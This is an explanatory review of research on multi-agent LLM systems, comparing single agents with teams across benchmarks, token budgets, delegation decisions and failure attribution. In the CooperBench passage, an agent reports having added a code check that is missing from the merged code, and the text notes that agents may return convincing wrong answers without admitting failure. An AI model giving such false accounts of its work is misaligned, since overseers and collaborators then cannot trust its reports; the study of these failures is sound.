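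| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information spread over several web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
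| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs such as system administration | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |

The centralised team gained the most in finance but succeeded half as often as a single agent in Minecraft. The average change across all teams and benchmarks is −0.3%, but it would be about −15% without the finance questions and about +10% without Minecraft.

On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each model attempted only 20 tasks, so its score in any one arrangement is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The averages across models are less uncertain, but a loss of 2% or 3% on software repair could easily be due to chance. Some SWE-bench Verified tests also reject correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them.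 This affects single agents and teams alike, so it probably hides differences between them more than it favours either.

### Why finance and Minecraft came out so differently

Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in records of individual runs. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent needed three actions: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the job among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third crafted anything, and the team also spent effort on messages.

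On a finance question about a merger, by contrast, the team did better than the single agent. The single agent searched the news, then company filings, and then followed leads one at a time, and its research was too narrow. In the team, one agent covered regulation and news, a second read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the companies' operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined what they found.

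The independent team's result complicates this explanation. It gained 57% in finance, about 70% of what the centralised team gained, even though its agents never exchanged messages and its aggregator only joined their outputs. Most of the benefit may therefore come from three agents covering more material than one, with the orchestrator adding the rest. Grading may also have helped, since experts wrote a rubric for each question and three joined answers have more chances than one to meet its criteria.

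An orchestrator seemed to catch some kinds of mistakes. Centralised teams overlooked previously established information 8% of the time, compared with a baseline of 16% to 25%, and contradicted themselves 9% of the time, compared with 12% to 19%. Hybrid teams had more lines of communication but also a 12% rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what.

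The run records make the explanation plausible, but they are not a test of it. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score, and finance (0.407) and Minecraft (0.419) scored almost the same. They conclude that the outcome depends on whether a task splits into independent parts, but they did not measure this separately, so a person deciding whether to delegate still has to judge it case by case. They also required every team to divide the work. An orchestrator that could choose to do a three-step job itself, as those in current products can, might have avoided much of the loss in Minecraft.

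### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same total budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. The step limits in their paper are hard to reconcile with this. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the decentralised team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds and three steps per round) and the centralised team's subagents could take up to 45.

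The teams used much of that extra room. A single agent took 7.2 reasoning turns on average and a centralised team took 27.7, which gives the overhead figure of 285%. Their overall success rates were almost the same, at 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agent had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and the team had 21.5. This implies that the team used about three times as many tokens.

If the teams did have a larger budget, their losses in Minecraft look worse, and their gains in finance are harder to credit to teamwork. A single agent with 45 steps might also have covered more of the merger, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

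### The 45% threshold

The best-known finding from the study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues derived this threshold from a regression, a statistical model that estimates how success varies with several factors at once. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero when $P$ is 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%.

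This break-even point is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that range alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it. The second number is uncertain too. Its p-value is 0.004 if the 260 results are treated as independent, but they come from only six benchmarks, and accounting for that raises the p-value to 0.105, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

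Kim and colleagues nevertheless call this their most robust result, because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor after the same correction. But its coefficient is positive, meaning that success tends to be higher where single agents do well. This is unsurprising and doesn't establish that extra agents stop helping there.

The full regression explains 37.3% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. A much simpler version, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36.0%. Kim and colleagues reported 51.3% in an earlier edition of the study, which had four benchmarks. Adding benchmarks for software repair and command-line work made the outcome harder to predict.

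They also checked the threshold against 16 pairs of model and benchmark from the two programming tests, and it held in 15. That is better evidence, and some of the differences are large. GPT-5 nano, a small model, fixed 5% of the bugs alone and 35% in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone and 55% in its best team. But five of the 15 matches depend on a difference of one task out of 20. Chance also produces some of this pattern, because a model that was lucky when working alone will tend to score lower in a team, and an unlucky one higher.

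The averages also have exceptions. On WorkBench, a single agent scored 62.9%, and the decentralised team still did better than it. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored only 34.4%, yet three of the four teams did worse. A high single-agent score is a reason to doubt that a team will add much, but 45% isn't a reliable cutoff.

### Predictions and error amplification

When Google announced the study in January 2026, it claimed that the regression picks the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks". In the revised paper, Kim and colleagues describe these as held-out configurations, which means new combinations of models and arrangements on benchmarks the regression had already used. They also tested the regression on the BrowseComp-Plus web tasks with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, at 56%. Hybrid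 teams scored 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did best with each model.

The 17.2-fold error amplification claimed for independent teams measures extra computation, not failed tasks. Across all six benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. That ratio is a better starting point for deciding how much checking a team needs.

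Error amplification didn't significantly predict success in the regression either (p = 0.66). It may still matter, but this design was unlikely to detect an effect. Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement the same amplification value on every benchmark, and did likewise for overhead and redundancy. With only five arrangements, the regression can hardly separate the effects of these properties.

### Team size and mixed models

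Adding agents can help up to a point, which varies with the model. In a smaller experiment with one to nine agents, Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in decentralised teams and gained less and less beyond five agents in centralised ones.

They also mixed strong and weak models within a team. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams scored slightly higher with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents than with the reverse: 42% against 37% with Claude models, 23% against 18% with Gemini, and 21% against 19% with GPT-5 models. The gaps are small for a test of 100 tasks, and teams using only the stronger model generally did better than either mix. Still, the results give some reason to question the common practice of saving money on the subagents.

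### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more directly in the experiments that accompany their proof. They limited *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. A single agent got the whole allowance, and each team split the same allowance among its members. The models had no tools and answered questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two general-knowledge collections whose questions require linking several facts.

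The table shows average accuracy over both collections and four models. In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps and workers solve them one after another. In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other before a judge decides. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
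|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent has a clear lead at 1,000 tokens, but debates and ensembles almost catch up by 10,000. The sequential team, which is most like workers passing a job from one to the next, stays about four points behind. Individual models sometimes differ from this pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate reached 47.0% and the ordinary single agent 41.9%.

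The teams' lead at 100 tokens is less meaningful than it looks. That limit leaves almost no room for reasoning, and Gemini models may exceed it because Google treats it as a guide. At the 100-token setting on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 124 words of visible reasoning as a single agent and 469 as a sequential team. Tran and Kiela also prompted single agents to consider several interpretations before answering. This helped Gemini models in many of the tests, so some of the teams' apparent advantage with Gemini may come from longer reasoning.

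On MuSiQue, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, only the sequential team on 72, and both on 265. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never reached, but it also strayed further from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the team had written down the correct answer while reasoning but gave a different final answer. Choosing the right system every time would raise accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%, but a real user would need some way to check which one was right.

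### When damaged reasoning favours the team

Tran and Kiela's theory allows that a team could do better when a single agent can't make good use of its context. They tested this on MuSiQue with Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, by damaging the reasoning the model had just written and then asking it for an answer. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning with random tokens, the single agent still did better than the sequential team. At 50% the gap narrowed, and at 70% the team was clearly ahead. Replacing words with a blank marker led to a similar reversal.

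Deleting words didn't produce a lasting reversal, and the single agent was slightly ahead again at the heaviest level of deletion. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic never changed the order. This matters because irrelevant material is much closer to what builds up in a real agent's context than random tokens in 70% of its reasoning. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but gives little guidance on when one would happen in ordinary work.

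### Teams designed by software

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design a team of agents automatically. Some choose the agents separately for each question, while others search for a good design in advance. The researchers compared these systems with *self-consistency*, in which one model attempts the problem five times and its most common answer is used.

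Jwalapuram and colleagues count this as a single-agent method because the attempts never interact. Tran and Kiela's ensemble works in nearly the same way, with a judge instead of a vote, but they count it as a team. So a finding that single agents beat teams can depend partly on how a paper defines a team. The practical comparison here is between simply repeating a task and dividing it among agents in an elaborate way.

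The table gives results with GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model in the experiment, along with the total cost of running each test.

| Test | One attempt | Five attempts and a vote | Best automated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 87.1% ($7) | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39) |
| HLE-Maths, very hard mathematics | 29.9% ($34) | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288) |
| SWE-bench Lite, software repair | 43.9% ($15) | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227) |
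| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 83.3% ($13) | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126) |
| SMFR, stock trades | 48.5% ($147) | 57.0% ($478) | 63.0% ($910) |

Even the best of the six designs for each test, chosen after the results were known, beat repeated attempts on only two of the five tests. One of the worst designs, MAS-Zero, cost $9,239 to run on the stock-trading problems and got 33.8% of them right, well below the score for a single attempt.

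Some details make the comparison less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. The teams' costs include the cost of searching for a design, which a company could spread over many later uses. The scores for one and five attempts are the best that Jwalapuram and colleagues observed across several sets of runs, which favours the simple methods. Another automated system, DyLAN, beat repeated attempts on the science questions at a lower cost with two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

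The automated teams showed little division of labour. With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. With GPT-4o, its accuracy on the science questions was 53.4% when the agents had expert roles, such as physicist or chemist, and 54.4% when they were all called "assistant". AFlow searches for the best workflow, and half of its 14 final designs asked the same question three times and combined the answers. The teams therefore often did the same thing as repeated attempts, but cost more.

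### A team designed by experts

The stock-trading test, which Jwalapuram and colleagues built, shows how a better division of labour can help. Each problem contains tables of share prices and a list of trades by two to six investors. One question might be which investor had the earliest chance to buy a certain share cheaply enough to reach a 1% overall profit. The model has to find each investor's trades, calculate the profit so far, work out the price that investor needed, and look for dates when the share was at or below that price. The steps for any one investor depend on one another, but each investor can be handled separately.

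The expert-designed team follows that structure. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and rules. For each investor, an extraction agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a calculation agent works only from those extracts. An ordinary Python program runs the work for each investor in parallel, passes results between the agents and picks the winner.

With this design, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 96.5%, while the cost rose only from $478 to $555. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, from 22.1% to 22.6%, because it kept making mistakes in the retrieval and calculations themselves.

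This is the most impressive gain in these comparisons, but the people who designed the team also designed the problems and knew which steps a solution needed. They did not test a single agent with the same written procedure and Python program. Some of the 39.5-point gain may come from the procedure, some from letting a program make the final comparison, and some from giving each agent a short, clean context. The source of the gain may not matter much to someone with a recurring job who knows how the work breaks down, because they can write the steps into the system once and reuse them. It matters more to a user who types a new request and hopes the software will find a good way to divide the work by itself.

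### Better use of a budget, or a bigger budget

Anthropic's 90.2% gain seems to conflict with most of these results. On its internal research test, the company compared a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Opus 4 alone, but it didn't publish the scores. If the maximum score is 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%, because a 90.2% improvement on anything higher would exceed the maximum. The team probably also used far more tokens, judging by the company's usage figures.

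A team might make better use of a fixed budget, or it might let a person use a larger budget productively. Anthropic's result is mainly evidence about the second. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a web-search test, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. These figures describe a correlation on one test and don't show that extra tokens would have improved performance. Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

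With a fixed budget, the evidence mostly favours one agent. Tran and Kiela's single agents matched or beat teams at most of the budget limits tested. Most of the automated team designs that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested did worse than repeated attempts by a single agent, and often cost more. The expert-designed team was the clear exception, solving far more problems for a similar price. Finance might be another exception, if Kim and colleagues' budgets were closer to equal than they appear from the reported figures.

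To show that a team makes a larger token budget useful, one has to compare it with simpler ways to use the same number of tokens. In Tran and Kiela's test on FRAMES, with a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, a single Qwen3-30B agent stopped after about 1,300 on average and got 26.3% right. The ensemble used about 5,600 tokens and also got 26.3%. The team made it possible to use about four times as many tokens, but accuracy did not improve.

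Teams compare more favourably on hard mathematics. GPT-5 scored 33.9% when it made five attempts and took a vote, at a cost of $116. An automated team called MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% for $147, and MAS-Zero scored 38.2% for $1,288. MAS-Orchestra's gain of 3.7 percentage points seems worth the extra $31, but MAS-Zero cost another $1,141 and added only 0.6 points.

In the search for board members, a single agent may be unable to use a larger token budget because the material outgrows its context window. But Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a single agent that periodically summarises its findings and clears its context. Its result therefore supports using a team over the single agent it tested, but doesn't show that a team is the best way to use the extra tokens.

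Token budgets also don't measure waiting time. A team that works in parallel can finish sooner, which could justify using one when there is a deadline, even if the answers are no better.

### Whether stronger models need teams less

The 45% threshold suggests that teams will matter less as models improve, because a single agent will leave less for a team to add. Jwalapuram and colleagues, however, found in their tests that more capable models gained more from teams, and they suggest that a model has to be fairly competent before a team can help it.

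Their stock-trading results suggest a way to reconcile these views. GPT-4o couldn't do the individual steps reliably, so dividing the job among copies of it achieved little. GPT-5 could do the steps but often failed to complete the whole chain, and it did much better as a team even though its success rate was already above 45%. A team should help most when a model can do the parts of a job but not the whole. A better model might therefore stop needing a team for easy jobs and start benefiting from one on harder jobs.

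Results with newer models are mixed, as this would predict. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 improved only from 45% alone to 48% in its best team, but Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Tran and Kiela tested several generations of Gemini on MuSiQue with no limit on thinking. The single agent and the sequential team both generally improved with newer models, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

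None of these experiments includes a model released since mid-2026, so they can't show how today's leading models compare. Results on the same benchmark can also differ widely between experiments. A single GPT-5 attempt scored 83% on BrowseComp-Plus in the experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 45% as a single agent in the one by Kim and colleagues. The two groups evidently set up the test differently, and neither score is much help in predicting performance on a user's own research task.

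### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the tasks in these experiments are short. A typical question in the finance benchmark would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. Trials in Kim and colleagues' experiment averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, and Tran and Kiela allowed at most 10,000 in their main tests. In Anchan and Sen's mathematical model, fresh contexts help only after a single agent's context has grown long enough to reduce its accuracy. Many of these comparisons may stop before that point, which would make them a poor guide to jobs that run for hours.

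The tasks are also fully specified, and a grader can compare each result with a known answer or a set of tests. The benchmarks don't reward an agent for noticing that a request is ambiguous, and they score a failed task the same whether the agent says it failed or returns a convincing wrong answer. In real work, requests are often vague, people may change their minds after seeing the first results, and several agents may have to edit the same document or codebase over days. CooperBench examines this last problem for code.

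Kim and colleagues also kept the instructions the same across arrangements and didn't tune them for each model. That makes the comparison fairer, but regular users of agents adjust their instructions when something goes wrong. Anthropic's engineers, for example, had to teach the lead agent how to describe a subtask. A benchmark score for an untuned team may therefore understate what a practised user can get from one, and it doesn't measure how much time the user spends on tuning.

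## What execution records show about how delegated work fails

A benchmark score gives only the share of tasks a team got wrong. To find out what happened in the failed runs, researchers use *execution records*, also called traces, which list the messages the agents sent, the tools they used and the results they got back. People read a sample of the records and label what went wrong in each. A language model then usually applies the same labels to far more records.

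Users of Anthropic's Research feature complained that its agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the agents were writing poor search queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. Once the company recorded full traces in production, the engineers could diagnose the failures and fix them systematically.

In early versions of Research, the lead agent also gave subagents assignments that were too vague, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. All three had followed the assignment, which didn't specify which shortage the user meant or how to divide the work.

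A record can show where work like this went wrong, but it seldom proves the cause. The vague assignment is a very plausible cause of the duplicated searches, but the subagents might have overlapped even with a better one. Testing this would mean running the job with both the original assignment and a rewritten one, then comparing the results. Each version would need many runs, because agents behave differently from run to run. Most studies of execution records don't include such a test.

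### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, created the list of failures that most later studies start from. They derived 14 types from a close reading of 150 records, then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents. Buteau, in *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, reports that the model's labels matched human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

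The 14 types form three groups. In one group, system-design failures, agents may ignore the task's instructions, step outside their role or keep repeating a step. The semiconductor assignment, which comes from another study, fits this group because the fault lay in how the system specified the work.

Misalignment between agents covers cases where one agent withholds something another needs, ignores what another has sent, or carries on when it should have asked for clarification. In one example from *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a programming agent asked its partner "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. Both agents kept working from assumptions that may have been incompatible.

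Verification failures occur when a team stops too early or approves incorrect work. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. One agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them, and the team gave the wrong character.

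*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the study, based on about 200 records, system design accounted for 41.8% of failures, misalignment for 36.9% and verification for 21.3%. Many of these failures, such as ignoring an instruction, repeating a step or stopping too early, can also happen with a single agent, so the percentages don't measure how much harm comes from dividing the work.

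Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, puts the failure rates across the seven frameworks at 41% to 87%. The models included the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a team would fail today.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to reduce failures in ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in an imaginary software company, by changing the hierarchy of roles and the way agents checked the work. Meiklejohn reports that adding a check against the high-level objective improved results by 15.6%. Even if that means 15.6 percentage points, a framework in the reported range would still fail on at least a quarter of its tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which reviews an early version of Cemri and colleagues' work, reports that clearer roles and better orchestration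 were not enough on their own.

The list is of limited use in design because, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, someone who knows only how a system is built can't use it to predict which of the 14 failures that system will have. The labels are also less certain than the percentages make them seem. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models that judged the same outputs against the same correct answers sometimes disagreed about the type of failure. Many faulty runs also finished without an error message, so a person who watches only for crashes would miss them.

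### Two agents on one codebase

CooperBench examines misalignment more closely by comparing two agents with one agent that does the same work. Khatua and colleagues wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each must add a different feature. Neither agent can see the other's assignment or files, but they can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

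The two features are always compatible. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features and checked that it passed every test. But the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77.3% of tasks, so the agents usually have to coordinate.

Across five models, the success rate was about 30% lower on average with two agents than with one agent building both features. The gap was larger for the best models. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent.

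Agents that could message each other did not complete significantly more tasks than agents that couldn't. They spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, and with four of the five models this reduced the number of conflicts when the software merged their changes. But they often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one run, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the parameter values that their features needed to share, and the merged program failed.

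Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to look for causes. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, meaning that one agent had explained its plan and the other worked as if it hadn't. For example, one agent said where it would insert a block of shared settings. Its partner received the message but worked as if that code would not exist.

Broken commitments accounted for 32% of the failures. An agent promised to add a check at particular lines of a file and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't verify the report because it couldn't open the other agent's files. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as the unanswered question about which approach to take.

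The drop in success is well supported because tests decided which runs passed. The causes are less certain because they come from the researchers' interpretation of only 50 runs, too few to be confident about which cause is most common. The tasks were also deliberately ill-suited to a team. Anthropic advises against using agent teams to edit the same file, and a product that let agents inspect each other's changes would make some of the broken promises easy to catch.

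Early planning and specific messages might help agents avoid merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should paste the exact interface they have agreed on and check that the parts fit before declaring the work finished. Rewording the prompts brought only marginal gains.

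In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each agent in CooperBench normally builds its own feature, so the larger teams may also have had more work, which could explain some of the drop.

### When agents should delegate

The CooperBench researchers decided in advance to divide the work, but in many current products the model decides whether to divide it. In *MS-EVAL*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make this decision on 166 office and research tasks, such as preparing a presentation from a survey of scientific papers. They judged that 89 of the tasks called for subagents and that one agent could handle the other 77 efficiently.

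*Missed delegation* is the share of the 89 tasks on which the model started no subagent to do part of the work. *Unnecessary delegation* is the share of the 77 tasks on which the model started at least one subagent. Ding and colleagues also ran every task with a single agent that could not delegate.

The table gives results for eight models that could each call on specialised subagents. The last two columns compare delegation with the single agent and are calculated from the indices that Ding and colleagues report. The change in success covers only tasks on which the model chose to delegate, and the cost covers only those that it solved.

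| Model | Missed delegation | Unnecessary delegation | Relative change in success | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −26% | 2.6 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | −15% | 1.9 times |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | +19% | 1.6 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | +3% | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | +29% | 1.0 times |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | −25% | 1.7 times |
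| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | +5% | 2.1 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | +2% | 2.0 times |

GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on 92% of the tasks that called for it and 94% of those that didn't, so its low rate of missed delegation is not a sign of good judgement. Kimi K3 delegated on about half the tasks that called for it and only 17% of the rest. It was the only model that improved its success rate without spending more.

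However, the right decision depends on the researchers' judgement. They marked a task as needing subagents if parts of it could run in parallel or if searching would clutter the main agent's context. In a further test, they told DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly when to delegate and what to hand over. It followed the plan closely but succeeded about as often as a single agent. It took about 13% fewer steps, by the study's measure of speed, but cost about 3.2 times as much. A missed delegation may therefore slow the work without making it worse.

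The software may also have favoured some models. Ding and colleagues ran every model in a modified version of Kimi Code, which is made by Moonshot AI, as is Kimi K3. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 may delegate better in their own makers' products.

Ding and colleagues compared the two runs of each task for all eight models to see why delegation helped or hurt. They classed 625 pairs as better with the option to delegate and 703 as worse. But in 305 of the better cases, the main agent never used a subagent. The researchers suggest that the instructions about delegation sometimes led it to a more efficient solution. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain many of these cases, especially since the main agent worked alone in 254 of the worse ones.

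When subagents helped, they mostly did so by keeping long material out of the main agent's context (148 cases) or by doing parts of the job at the same time (129 cases). In 124 cases, the model solved the task with or without subagents but spent more when it delegated unnecessarily. In more than half of the tasks that the single agent solved and the team failed, a subagent's failure carried through to the final result. Checking what the subagent returned might have caught some of these failures.

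### Whether weaker models can delegate

Delegation also requires the orchestrator to write a usable assignment and make sense of what comes back. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, report that some models can't do this reliably. They work for Writer, a company that sells software for running agents, and they tested that software with six models. On tasks that required delegation to subagents, the scores were:

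| Model | Delegation score |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

Ali and colleagues call this a *capability floor*, a level of ability below which giving a model the option to delegate produces failures instead of useful work. They recommend turning delegation off for models below it.

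The experiment doesn't show that these models would have done better alone, because Writer's older software had no subagents and so produced no scores to compare with. On other tasks, the newer software lowered 7 of the 48 scores by more than 0.02. All seven belonged to the three smaller models, five of them to Qwen 3.6. The newer software differed from the older in many ways, including how it handled tools and long histories, so delegation may have had little to do with those losses.

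The study is also small, with 22 tasks. Language models graded the results, and Writer's own model received the highest delegation score. Because Writer has a commercial interest in the software looking good, its warning about weaker models is somewhat more credible.

MS-Eval also suggests that the floor doesn't depend on general ability alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the smaller models in that test, did about as well with subagents as without, while GPT-5.6-Sol did considerably worse with them. How often a model delegates and how well the surrounding software suits it also seem to matter.

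### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a run fails, someone has to work out which agent went wrong and when, in order to repair the system or decide who is accountable. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. They usually look for the *decisive error*, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If no single correction would have done that, the decisive error is the action whose correction would have helped most.

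The Unlambda record shows why this can be hard. At step 8 of 15, the web-search agent returned the incomplete definitions, and the orchestrator passed them on at step 9. At step 12, another agent made up a solution from them. Wang and colleagues identify step 12 as the decisive error because fixing either earlier step would have helped but not fully resolved the failure. Someone reading the record without that analysis could reasonably blame step 8, where the problem first appeared.

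The DCFA method first has a language model mark every apparent mistake in an execution record. The model then maps which steps depended on which and picks one as the likely cause of the failure. Finally, the method estimates how far correcting that step and the steps connected to it would have moved the result toward the right answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 184 failed runs in which people had already identified the decisive error. The table shows how often each method picked the step with that error, averaged over six models.

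| Method | Short records (about 9 steps) | Long records (about 52 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Examine one step at a time | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ECHO, the best earlier method on average | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

The best method misses the decisive step in about four out of five long records. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of any single model on these records, at 24.1%. Newer models may do better, but current workflows can have far more than 52 steps.

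These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because DCFA uses the correct answer to the task. A manager whose agents have produced a flawed market report usually doesn't have a correct version to compare it with. DCFA also uses a language model to estimate what would have happened if a step had been corrected, without rerunning the team, so even a confident attribution is a hypothesis about the cause. The method takes about five minutes per record, compared with 15 seconds for reading the whole record at once.

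### Mistakes that teams recover from

A failed run may contain mistakes that did not cause it to fail. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and respond over several rounds. They labelled 3,211 failed debates and, for comparison, 500 that had reached the right answer. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error.

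The errors that seem to matter are agreeing too early and sticking to a wrong interpretation of the question. Agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong interpretation in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Other errors were about as common in both groups. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, and errors in using tools or evidence appeared in 39% and 38%.

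Some of this difference follows from how the categories are defined. Pitre and colleagues found a failure to recover or correct a mistake in 94.9% of failed debates, but when a debate ends with a wrong answer, the agents have, almost by definition, failed to correct a mistake. The labelling model wasn't given the outcome when it compared the two groups, which reduces this problem, but its input still showed how each discussion ended.

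Mistakes by individual agents were most common in the first round of debate. Problems with agreement became more common in the second, when agents first saw each other's answers. If the majority was wrong, it usually stayed wrong. Agents that started in a correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to change it in 13.5%.

Pitre and colleagues also compared team designs on the same questions, changing one feature at a time, which gives better evidence of causes than reading records alone. On questions that required linking several facts, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Neither increasing the team from three agents to seven nor giving the agents explicit roles made a significant difference.

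Agents also grew more confident during a debate even when they were wrong, so their reported confidence is a poor guide to which answers a person should check. As an alternative, Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict one round ahead when agents would agree too early, using signs such as disagreement and changes of answer. It identified 69% of the debates in which this was about to happen, and 60% of its warnings were correct.

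These results all come from debates among fairly small or older open models. They are most relevant to workflows in which agents discuss or vote on claims before a person sees them. Agents that divide a job and pass files to one another may fail in other ways.

### What better models have and haven't fixed

None of these studies tests several generations of models on the same tasks, so the evidence of progress is indirect. Stronger models seem to handle the mechanics of delegation more reliably. In Writer's tests, the strongest models completed delegated tasks about twice as often as the weakest. In the debates, a weaker model, Qwen-14B, failed more often than an OpenAI model on general-knowledge questions, mainly because its answers drifted from round to round.

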